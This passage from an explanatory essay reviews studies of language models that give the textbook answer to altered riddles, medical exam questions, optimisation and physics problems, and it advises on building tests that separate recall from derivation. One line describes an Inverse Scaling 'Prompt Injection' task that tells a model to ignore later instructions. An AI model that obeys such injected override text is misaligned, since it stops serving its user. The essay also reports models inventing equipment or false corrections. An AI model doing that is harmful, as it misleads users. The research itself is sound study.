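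Size could account for much of the gap between the specialised optimisation models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the general-purpose DeepSeek model, which has 685 billion. The special training may also have taught templates instead of modelling. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with code. After training on reference solutions, Llama 3.1 8B wrote programs for altered tasks that were about twice as similar to the original solutions as those it wrote before.

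MIPLIB-NL wasn't designed to detect recall. Its problems are not altered versions of textbook ones, and many have more than 10,000 variables and constraints. Among the general-purpose models' failures, 48.3% were modelling errors, such as a missing capacity limit, and 45.0% were programs that didn't run. A model that omitted a limit may have recalled a template without one, or it may have lost track of the limit in a long description. Problem size doesn't fully explain the failures, because average accuracy was only 32.3% even on the smallest problems.

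Fu and colleagues designed a benchmark to detect template matching. It describes nine industrial problems in business language and includes "anti-template traps", details that make the standard model give a poor or impossible plan. For example, a description might say that a factory runs three shifts and can process 500 metres of film in each, but its inspectors can check only 200 metres per shift. A standard production model would plan for 1,500 metres a day, but only 600 could be inspected, so the backlog would grow by 900 metres a day. Giving language models the same description with and without the inspection limit would show whether they had used that limit.

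Newer models are better at optimisation in general. In *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), 11 general-purpose models found the correct optimum in 69.1% of 6,171 runs on a different set of problems. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) reports strong results in operations research, the field that studies such planning problems, from models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Part of their advantage over the usual methods may come from little-used ideas already in the literature. If so, recall helped because the remembered method suited the problem. The study leaves open whether the models would do as well on a class of problems with no established literature.

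## Medical questions with an unusual detail

A doctor who sees a drowsy patient on blood thinners will think of bleeding in the brain, and on medical exams that is usually the right answer. In mARC-QA, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions, reflexes like this lead to the wrong answer. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote the questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025). They were testing whether models show the Einstellung effect, people's tendency to stick with a familiar method when it no longer suits the problem.

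Each question uses at least one of three devices:

- **A familiar cue with a fact that cancels it.** The blood thinners suggest a brain bleed, but another detail rules one out.
- **Missing information.** A treatment looks tempting, but the doctor doesn't yet know enough to justify it. Just over half of the questions include an option to find out more.
- **A shifted threshold.** A measurement would normally be alarming, but the usual limit doesn't apply to this patient. In one question, a man who has lived his whole life on a space station has low blood pressure by Earth's standards and appears to be asleep. The correct answer is to try to wake him. GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure.

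The questions require only basic medical knowledge. Three physicians reviewed each one, and it stayed in the test if at least two thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate.

### A patient without a brain

One question describes a lethargic 40-year-old with the fictional "Nobrain syndrome", who has no brain, eyes or limbs. He is on life support and takes warfarin and aspirin, both of which make bleeding more likely. His EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, lacks a rhythm that healthy people show. The task is to decide what the doctor should do immediately.

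| Option | Assessment |
|---|---|
| CT scan for bleeding inside the skull | He has no brain that could bleed |
| MRI scan for a stroke | He has no brain that could have a stroke |
| Repeat the EEG | The rhythm comes from the brain, so its absence is expected |
| Give plasma and vitamin K | These counteract warfarin, but nothing suggests that he is bleeding |
| Obtain additional history | Correct, because the lethargy may be nothing new |

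GPT-4o chose plasma and vitamin K for the patient without a brain, explaining that the lethargy and abnormal EEG suggested bleeding inside the skull. That inference would be sensible for almost any other patient, so the model plausibly recalled the textbook answer. However, a model might also treat the question as garbled, because it isn't clear what lethargy would mean in this patient.

Another of the questions that Kim and colleagues print shows a different kind of error. A four-year-old with broken legs has a blood pressure of 55/30, measured on his right arm. He was born without a left arm and lost his right forearm a month ago. OpenAI's o1 noticed the amputation, distrusted the reading and chose to repeat it on the boy's forehead, adding that specialised cuffs exist for this. They don't, and the correct answer was to start intravenous fluids. Rechecking a doubtful reading is a familiar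 habit, but o1 also had to invent a piece of equipment to justify it. (A cuff normally goes on the upper arm, which the boy still has, so the reading may have been fine. Fluids are the best option on the list either way.)

### Scores and confidence on mARC-QA

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and o1 with 48%. Most others scored below 50%. Kim and colleagues didn't write an ordinary version of each question or report how often models chose the trap, so we can't tell from these scores which errors came from recall.

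The researchers also concluded that the models were overconfident, although the models' answers included no confidence ratings. They asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and used the agreement between the answers as the model's confidence. They then calculated a Brier score, which squares the gap between confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. A wrong answer that appears in 14 of the 15 runs scores $(14/15)^2\approx0.87$, while a right one scores $(1/15)^2\approx0.004$.

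A model can repeat a wrong answer without giving it a high probability. Kim and colleagues switched off the randomness in the models' word choice where they could, and a few days' difference in age hardly changes the prompt, so a model would tend to repeat even an answer that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Their result still shows that asking the same model again is a poor way to catch these errors.

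On 20 of the 100 questions, at least three of the five physicians were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of those 20 questions and consistently wrong on 40%. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced inconsistent answers. This argument is reasonable for ambiguous questions, but a mistake in the answer key would make a good model look consistently wrong. They did inspect the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most physicians missed, and found no systematic flaws.

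### Newer models match the physicians

By January 2026 the gap had closed. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to newer models. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 75%. Scores for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast, all with extended reasoning, were not significantly different from the physicians' 66%. With only five physicians, the margin of error for their score runs from 55% to 75%, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

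GPT-5.1 also got the question about the four-year-old right. The questions and answers have been public since early 2025, though, so some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

Shidara and colleagues suggest that the best models may be less prone to the Einstellung effect than people. They base this on the top five models, which were consistently right on 55–70% of the 20 questions that most physicians missed. But choosing questions because physicians missed them guarantees that physicians look bad, just as choosing the questions that Claude missed would make physicians look better.

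### Paired cases in which the diagnosis changes

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired each altered case with an ordinary version. They made 5,383 pairs, covering 49 diseases, from computer-generated patients. The altered case keeps most of the original patient's story but replaces the key symptoms, so that a competing disease becomes the correct diagnosis. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96% of them valid.

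The table shows how often four models diagnosed the original case correctly, and what they then said about the altered one.

| Model | Original correct | Of those, kept the old diagnosis | Of those, found the new diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% |

The third column is close to a canonical-answer rate. Its figures look terrible partly because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose patients for whom two diseases were almost equally likely. A model that narrowed each case to those two diseases and picked one at random would get half of the original cases right and keep the old diagnosis in half of the altered ones. GPT-5's 54% and 52% are not far from that.

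The last column is better evidence of a bias towards the old diagnosis, because the coin-tosser would give the old and new diagnoses equally often. GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis nearly twice as often as it found the new one, and Gemini three times as often. The cause could still be a missed detail, since GPT-5 completely ignored the key symptoms in more than 35% of the errors analysed.

These cases aren't well known, so a model can't have memorised a standard answer to each one as it can with a riddle. But it may have learned that a certain group of symptoms usually means a certain disease.

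### Removing the correct option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues published a simpler experiment, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in JAMA Network Open in August 2025. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient and the question unchanged. A clinician then judged the new option to be correct in 68 of them.

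| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, held up best. (The published margins of error are all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to come from a set of 74 questions instead of the final 68.)

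All six models are now old, and newer ones do better on the unaltered exam. GPT-5 scored 95.6% on MedQA in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*. But when Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) tried several changes of format on three sets of medical questions in *ReMedQA*, the replaced option lowered accuracy the most. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 64% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 55%. All three scored above 80% in every other format.

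Some of that drop may come from faulty questions. Many exam questions ask for the best option, and once it is removed, the second-best may become a defensible answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question whose answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" is arguably right, because it is the stage just before. Bedi and colleagues' clinician rejected 32 of their 100 questions. Cocchieri and colleagues don't describe a similar check, and if the same share of their altered questions were faulty, even a perfect model would score only about 68%.

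### Is "none of the other answers" harder in itself?

Bedi and colleagues reason that a model that truly worked through the medicine would score the same on both versions. But Tam and colleagues cite an educational study in which students' average scores fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. That drop is larger than those of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Bedi and colleagues didn't test any humans, so nobody knows how far doctors' scores would have fallen on the same 68 questions.

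The option might be hard for several reasons. To choose it, a model has to reject every other answer, while the original question only requires it to recognise one good answer. Exam writers also seldom make it the correct answer, as *None of the Others* (2025) notes, so a model trained on ordinary exams learns to avoid it. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests that models pick whichever option looks least wrong. A model that does this will prefer a specific treatment that is nearly right to a vague statement about the others.

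Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions with this option. Its accuracy when "none of the above" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its score on ordinary questions stayed at about 63%, so it probably hadn't learned many new facts. It had partly learned to choose "none of the above" more often, since its accuracy when that option was wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

Good recall should raise a model's score in this experiment, because the remembered answer is missing from the options, not wrong as it was in the altered boat problem. For example, the correct answer to one of the MedQA questions was "Reassurance". A model that remembered this would fail to find it and correctly choose "None of the other answers". The change does expose a model that depends on seeing the right words among the options.

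### Parents who have already agreed

The altered surgeon puzzle comes from a study in npj Digital Medicine that also changed well-known medical ethics cases. In one of these cases, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and the standard answer is that doctors should override the refusal. The researchers rewrote the case so that the parents had already consented. According to Mount Sinai, many models still recommended overriding them.

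This error is stronger evidence of recall than a fall in exam scores, because the models' answer depends on a refusal that the new text contradicts. The same is true of the surgeon puzzle, whose altered text names the father as the surgeon. The changes don't make either problem harder and, if anything, make both trivial.

Mount Sinai's account says only that the researchers tested several commercial models, and gives no figures for individual ones. It is therefore good evidence that models made this error in 2025, but it doesn't show how common the error was then or is now.

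### From exam questions to patients

High exam scores overstate what models can do with a medical problem. Cocchieri and colleagues showed three models only the answer options, without the question, and they still picked the correct one roughly 40–50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The options evidently contain clues that a model wouldn't have with a real patient.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 42% would be unreliable in a clinic, where unfamiliar cases are common. But the patients in their questions hadn't changed, so the drop is weak evidence about how models handle unfamiliar cases. Kim and colleagues are more careful. They accept that doctors are unlikely to meet the patients described in the questions, and say that they weren't trying to predict clinical competence.

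Estimating harm would require several numbers that these studies didn't measure. Suppose that one case in 50 has a detail that makes the usual response wrong, that a model misses it 40% of the time, and that the doctor fails to notice the mistake in a quarter of those cases. Then bad advice would get through in

$$\frac1{50}\times0.4\times\frac14=\frac1{500}$$

of all cases. The exam studies can inform only the 40%, and even that could change if the model could ask questions or examine test results as they came in.

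The consequences of these errors also vary widely. In the transfusion case, the child gets blood whether the doctors override the parents or accept their consent, so the main danger is a delay while someone applies for an unnecessary court order. Looking for a forehead cuff might waste a few minutes. Giving norepinephrine to a man who is only asleep could injure him, but mARC-QA scores that error the same as the cuff error.

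## Why the familiar answer wins, and how the cases differ

GPT-4o prescribed norepinephrine for a man who was asleep, and Kimi K3 multiplied a correct charge by $e$. Both gave a familiar wrong answer, but they went wrong at different points.

### Four points at which a response can fail

A model may miss the change in an altered problem and never use the new condition in its working. It may notice the change but then ignore it, often by deciding that the problem can't be meant as written. It may derive the right result and then replace it with a more usual one. Or it may be unable to solve the altered problem.

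Recall of the textbook answer explains the failure when a model misses the change, notices it but then drops it, or replaces a correct result with the textbook one. A model that can't solve the changed problem may also give the textbook answer, but it would still have been wrong if it hadn't remembered that answer.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains some of the clearest examples of models ignoring a change to a problem. One of its puzzles starts from Fibonacci's rabbits, in which every adult pair produces a new pair each month, but makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model considered this reading, dismissed it as trivial and treated the pair as temporarily infertile, which led back to the Fibonacci sequence.

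| Case | What the response shows | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting boat (o1) | Uses the speed of a boat under power | Misses the change |
| Self-propelled particle (Gemini models) | Every step also fits the standard particle | Misses the change |
| Ants that all walk clockwise | Rereads the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" | Drops the change |
| Infertile rabbits | Turns "permanently" into "temporarily" | Drops the change |
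| Noether charge (Kimi K3) | Derives the right formula, then rescales it | Replaces the result |
| Symmetry factors (GPT-5.6-Sol) | Finds all three factors, then adds their reciprocals | Replaces the result |
| Formulas outside their range (open models) | Does much better once the prompt supplies the right formula | Cannot solve it |
| Staggered flux (GPT-4o) | Leaves site coordinates in the energy | Cannot solve it |

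Some responses are hard to classify. Gemini 2.0 Flash set the flux angle but then wrote a formula without it. It may have dropped the change to the problem, or it may have been unable to do the derivation.

The subjects differ mainly in how the change affects the amount of work needed. Riddles and school problems usually take less work after the change, or about the same, so the model can nearly always solve them, and when it fails, it has probably missed the change or noticed it and then dropped it. The flux problem and many of AlgoBench's contest problems take more work after the change, and many of those failures happen because the model can't solve the new problem. The best models on QFT-Bench can usually solve the problems, so a replaced result stands out there. Medicine poses a different difficulty because a doctor can often defend more than one diagnosis.

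Jang and colleagues also estimated how often models notice a change but then ignore it, rather than missing it altogether. A language model read the opening paragraphs of each response and judged whether they reflected the altered condition. On 80 puzzles with trivial answers, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, reasoning at length, recognized the altered condition in 96% of its responses but solved only 37% of the puzzles. About 95% of its wrong answers came after it had recognized the change. The 80 puzzles are variations on only ten ideas, so that share could differ on another set.

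### The strong prior as a calculation

A short calculation shows how a model could register a condition and still answer as if it weren't there.

Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 texts that begin like the surgeon puzzle are the original and one is an alteration. The model then reads a phrase that names the father as the surgeon. Suppose this phrase is 100 times likelier in an alteration than in the original, where it could appear only through a slip or a clumsy paraphrase. The probability that the text is still the original puzzle is

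$$\frac{999\times1}{999\times1+1\times100}=\frac{999}{1099}\approx0.91.$$

The phrase is strong evidence for the alteration, but the original is still more probable because it was so much more probable before the phrase was considered. The phrase would have to be 999 times as likely under the alteration as under the original to make the two readings equally probable.

The result depends heavily on how famous the problem is. If only nine in ten texts were the original, the same phrase would cut the original's probability to 9/109, or about 8%.

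The car-wash experiments show a similar pattern in real models. Li and colleagues measured the preference for walking in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Multiplying odds means adding log-odds, so in the surgeon example the original starts at 6.9, the phrase subtracts 4.6, and 2.3 remains. On the car-wash question, six of the seven models still favoured walking, by 2.2 to 13.8, and even 2.2 means odds of nine to one. The need to bring the car pushed every model towards driving, by 2.0 to 10.1 on average compared with a trip to a coffee shop, but at short distances this wasn't enough to make those six models favour driving.

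The calculation gets the direction right, but models don't weigh evidence that way. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) examined how 14 models react when some inputs contradict a simple rule but fit a richer one. After three such inputs, the models' predictions moved by between 0.09 and 0.43 of the shift that probability theory prescribes. A calculation like the one above would give more than 0.80, even with a starting probability of 0.5% for the richer rule. The models also changed their predictions for cases that the richer rule didn't cover, so they were reacting to the simple rule's failures without adopting the rule that explained them.

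If models discount a changed phrase in a riddle to the same degree, they favor the original more than its frequency alone would suggest. With a discount factor of 0.43, evidence of 100 to 1 for the change counts as only about 7 to 1, and the original keeps a probability of 99%. Nobody has measured this factor for famous riddles, so this calculation is only an illustration.

### Evidence that frequency matters

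Early evidence for strong priors came from a contest for tasks that language models do worse as they get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that it drew 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. They attribute four of the winning tasks to a strong prior:

- **Memo Trap** asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". The familiar ending is "fonder".
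- **Redefine** sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit.
- **Resisting Correction** asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors".
- **Prompt Injection** tells the model to ignore any later instructions and then gives it one.

Whenever people checked the intended answers, they agreed with them. Larger models did worse because they knew the familiar version better. A model that has barely learned a proverb has little to override. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Prompt Injection fits this explanation less well, since larger models may instead be better at following the later instruction.

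The trend did not hold for every task. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google models of up to 540 billion parameters on the 11 tasks. The largest was trained with five times as much computation as the largest model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. All these models are now obsolete, so the contest is better evidence about what causes the error than about how often it happens today.

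*Embers of Autoregression* separates two effects of frequency, one of which concerns how common the task is. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

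The other effect is a bias toward likely answers. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A similar bias could explain Kimi K3's charge. The model had understood and solved the problem, so it can't have gone wrong by mistaking the problem for another one, but the rescaled formula was the more usual thing to write at the end.

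Reasoning models reduced the effect of a task's rarity more than the effect of an answer's likelihood. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, but it needed much more reasoning for the rarer task. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. A gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared on harder versions of the tasks.

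A model can also respond to the grammatical pattern of a sentence. Zewe's *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* describes a 2025 study in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere trained models on data where each topic always came with the same grammatical pattern. The models often gave the usual answer even after the researchers replaced the words with nonsense, and often failed when the same question had a new grammatical form. For example, a model that links the pattern of "Where is Paris located?" with geography might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The researchers found the same behavior in GPT-4 and Llama. This fits the models' higher scores on retold puzzles such as the one about the chameleons.

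Retelling a puzzle doesn't always hide the original, though. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) disguised several classic probability puzzles, but some of the stronger models still recognised them. One was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and switching doors doubles the chance of winning. In the altered version, the contestant should not switch, but several models still advised it.

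### Memory and context inside the model

Experiments on a model's internal activity can show whether information from its training competes with information in the prompt. In 2023 Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick gave small open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. How often the models answered with the stated city depended strongly on how often the country and the city appeared in the training data.

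The researchers also found that some attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, favoured either the remembered capital or the stated one. By strengthening or weakening a single head, they could shift the balance from memory towards the prompt and raise the share of answers that used the stated city to 88%, without changing the models' stored knowledge.

In 2025 Yihuai Hong and colleagues found a related pattern in several open models. One direction in the models' overall activity separated questions that call for reasoning from those that call for memory, and pushing the activity along that direction changed how well the models reasoned.

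These results are evidence that a model's memory and its prompt do compete to determine the answer. But a prompt that states a false capital for a country is much simpler than an altered riddle, and large reasoning models may resolve the competition differently. The experiments also don't show what happens when a model derives the right formula over several pages and then changes it.

### Could the model be correcting a misprint?

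In the calculation above, the original puzzle had a probability of 91% partly because people make slips. If someone asks a well-known riddle with one word out of place, it could be sensible to guess that they meant the original and answer that. Responding to a version of this objection, Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick in a riddle may be statistically rational, but say the models still aren't checking whether this particular riddle has one.

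The objection is also weak because, even if a slip is likely, the model can say so. A reply such as "If the surgeon is the father, as you wrote, the answer is the father, but the usual riddle has a different answer" would serve both users who made a slip and users who meant the change. A model that answers the original without telling the user makes the substitution hard to notice.

The obvious test is to tell the model that the wording is intended. If that statement were also 100 times more likely when the change is deliberate than when it is a slip, it would reduce the probability that the original problem was meant from 91% to 9%, and most of the errors should disappear.

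Most of the errors remained when models were told to trust the literal wording. Yan and colleagues' instruction to do so reduced the average gap between original and altered text problems only from 52 points to 47. Jang and colleagues tried three such hints with Qwen3-32B on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's accuracy rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the hint.

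A few models gained much more. GPT-4.5 rose from 18% to 41% on Yan and colleagues' altered questions about images, many of which show famous optical illusions. Without the instruction, it may often have been answering the question the user seemed to mean, although the instruction also lowered its score on the original questions from 91% to 77%.

Examples helped about as much as the instruction. When Yan and colleagues showed nine leading models five other altered problems with their solutions, accuracy rose by about 10 points. Showing the models the original version of the problem, along with the instruction about literal wording, raised accuracy by 12.5 points. With that help, o1 still solved only 49% of the altered problems.

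Asking a model to restate the problem would show whether it had registered the change. The closest measurement is Jang and colleagues' check of the model's opening paragraphs, which Qwen3-32B nearly always passed before going wrong. Passing means the model hadn't missed the change, but it could still have suspected a misprint. A model can restate a condition correctly and then decide that the user didn't mean it, which Jang and colleagues saw often enough to name "input distrust".

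The best evidence against the misprint explanation comes from problems that no slip could produce. One of Jang and colleagues' prompts included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model called that statement a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In *MATHEMAGIC*, eight worked examples consistently gave the plus sign a new meaning, which is very unlikely to happen through misprints. Qwen2.5 72B still did far worse with the familiar symbols than with letters.

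Some models seem more likely to correct people who write carelessly. In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, the blogger shubhamg asked Claude Opus 4.8 about an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld* in which Jerry takes a lie-detector test. The question correctly named Jerry, but the model often replied that George, the show's habitual liar, took the test. With the chat website's system prompt in place, it made this false correction in 14 of 30 attempts when the message was full of typos and in 5 of 30 when it was tidy. This is only one question, but the difference is large enough to matter for test design, since most benchmarks contain only tidy prompts.

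Suspected misprints therefore explain a minority of the errors in these tests, and a larger share for some models than for others.

### Water jars and Moses's ark

People also give familiar answers to changed problems. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. In a typical problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the big jar, then pour off the first jar once and the small jar twice:

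$$127-21-3-3=100.$$

Luchins gave people several problems that could be solved by the same method, then asked them to measure 25 units using jars that held 28, 76 and 3 units. The practised method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, which is wrong, while 28 − 3 = 25 solves the problem in one step. Many people who had practised the long method failed to find the short one, though people who hadn't practised found it easily. Kim and colleagues looked for this effect, known as the Einstellung effect, in medical questions.

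The Moses illusion is closer to a missed change. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. People are more likely to miss the error when the wrong word is similar to the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives the example of a trivia question that calls Snoopy, the comic-strip dog, a cat. Many people don't notice, but they are more likely to object if the question calls him a mouse. One explanation is that people check a sentence against memory only until it matches well enough.

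That explanation would fit the drifting boat, because "drifts downstream" is close to "sails downstream" and o1 used the usual method. It fits the infertile rabbits less well, because Qwen3-32B usually noted the changed condition before going wrong, whereas someone who falls for the Moses illusion doesn't notice that Moses had no ark.

Luchins's subjects also picked up the habit in a few minutes from a handful of problems, while a model acquires it in training. The closest equivalent to his experiment is to put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which made Gemini 2.5 Flash reuse the old algorithm more often on AlgoBench. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tried to reproduce the experiment more directly by giving GPT-4o and two Llama models worked examples before mathematics problems. The examples improved accuracy and didn't change the number of steps. The study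 treats the models' need for several steps as a sign of a mental set, but that is doubtful when extra steps lead to more correct answers.

People and models err in opposite directions on riddles. Fascendini and colleagues found that people looked for a trick in 12% of their answers to altered riddles, compared with 50% for the models. On the original riddles, most of the people's errors came from taking the text too literally.

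However, that comparison makes people look better than it should. They solved only about half of the original riddles, and the researchers discarded the few answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so most participants had no standard answer to recall. A fairer test would first teach people the original riddles, as Luchins did with his jars, and then give them the altered versions.

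### Larger models, longer reasoning and newer training

Making a model larger does not reliably fix the problem. On the contest's strong-prior tasks, larger models did worse over a wide range of sizes, and Li and colleagues found no steady trend with size in the preference for walking to the car wash. More capable models do tend to do better overall. In Yan and colleagues' tests, models with higher scores on the original problems usually scored higher on the altered ones too, and on QFT-Bench the stronger half of the models made far fewer strong-prior errors.

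Longer reasoning removed most of GPT-5.5's errors on textbook problems whose usual formula no longer applied, but Jang and colleagues found no such benefit on their trivial puzzles when they compared models with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | Registered the change, without | Registered the change, with | Correct, without | Correct, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 96% | 68% | 37% |
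| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 97% | 65% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 80% | 97% | 54% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 94% | 66% | 66% |

With extended reasoning, the Qwen models detected the change more often but still got many more puzzles wrong. The type of problem may explain the conflicting results. Longer reasoning provides room for the extra work needed when a formula no longer applies. But when an edit makes a puzzle trivial, a model geared toward hard problems may treat the easy answer as evidence that it misread the puzzle. The models also come from different years, so newer training could explain some of the difference.

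Jang and colleagues found the same trade-off within one model, using altered AIME problems. When they cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, its score on the altered problems rose from 30% to 51%, while its score on the original ones fell from 73% to 29%. The altered problems were evidently easier for the model than the originals when its reasoning was cut short, so their difficulty can't explain its low score on them when it reasoned at full length.

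Long reasoning can also entrench an early mistake. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive versions of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It examined 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models. The mistaken belief typically formed in the first steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning then built on it. The models tended to invent evidence for that belief, especially when they thought for longer or had already worked out a correct alternative. These errors came from misreading images, not from recalling familiar answers, and a sample of failures can't show how often reasoning corrects a mistake. But the pattern resembles a dropped change, in which the model has the right reading available but its reasoning leads it to reject that reading.

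Newer training has helped more consistently. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, gave university exam questions to models from mid-2024 to late 2025. One question required the inverse Lorentz transformation, which converts a moving observer's measurements back into those of an observer at rest. Early models consistently used the standard version, which is much more common in textbooks and has a minus sign where the inverse has a plus:

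$$x'=\gamma(x-vt),\qquad x=\gamma(x'+vt').$$

At 60% of the speed of light, $\gamma$ is 1.25. If the moving observer places an event 4 light-seconds away at a time of 5 seconds, the inverse formula gives a distance of 8.75 light-seconds for the stationary observer. Using the standard formula by mistake gives 1.25 light-seconds. GPT-4o scored 85% across all the mechanics questions. On a shorter selection from the same exam, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 99% or higher.

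A model's release date is still a poor guide to how well it will do. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month, yet Gemini did far better on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles. Both answered without extended reasoning, so the gap must come from some other difference in how Google and Anthropic built them.

Anthropic's next generation of models did much better on the *Seinfeld* question. Without the website's instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly corrected the user in 19 of 30 attempts, and Opus 5 in two. But shubhamg found that when Opus 5 failed, it gave the same false story about George. This happened about as often with more reasoning as with less.

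## Building and scoring a test that separates derivation from recall

The *Seinfeld* comparison uses only one question. A tester needs many problems, and several versions of each, to estimate how often a model gives the textbook answer to altered problems and how much of that is due to recall.

Malek and colleagues gave their puzzle writers this example. A hundred closed lockers stand in a row. One person opens every locker, the next closes every second locker, and the next changes every third one, opening it if closed and closing it if open. This continues until 100 people have walked past. How many lockers are open?

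Each locker is opened or closed once for every divisor of its number. Divisors come in pairs, such as 3 × 4 for locker 12, so most lockers change an even number of times and end up closed. Lockers with square numbers stay open because one divisor pairs with itself, as in 4 × 4 = 16. There are ten squares from 1 to 100, so the textbook answer is 10. In the altered version, only the first two people walk past, which leaves 50 lockers open. Gemini answered 10 to both versions.

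### Writing and checking an altered problem

The first step is to ask the model the original problem several times, in separate conversations. If it can't produce the original answer, 10, a wrong answer to the altered version can't be recall of that answer.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check on security puzzles, in which the solver analyses a compiled program to find a hidden string. It gave models only the puzzle's description and asked for the string, so a correct answer had to come from memory. Models could do this for puzzles from one collection but hardly at all for those from another. For the locker puzzle, a tester could give only the sentence "A hundred lockers stand in a row, all closed" and ask how many are open at the end. A model that says 10 has recognised the puzzle, because the sentence doesn't contain enough information to calculate the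 answer.

The next step is to change one condition so that the answer changes. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), which altered puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, also required that the edit be small and that the new puzzle be about as difficult and have a single correct solution. Edits often leave the answer unchanged. In the locker problem, for example, the answer is still 10 with 120 lockers and 120 people, because the next square after 100 is 121. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *ALGOBENCH*, discarded 347 of 1,212 candidate programming problems because the original problem's solution still worked.

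It also helps to choose problems with many possible answers. If the only options are yes and no, every wrong answer to the altered version is the canonical one, so the canonical-answer rate equals the error rate and adds no information.

The next step is to solve the altered problem by two independent methods. For the lockers, you can count the odd-numbered ones and also write a short program that opens and closes them. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, also used two different methods to calculate every limit in their engineering problems about overloaded steel beams and disks that spin too fast to hold together.

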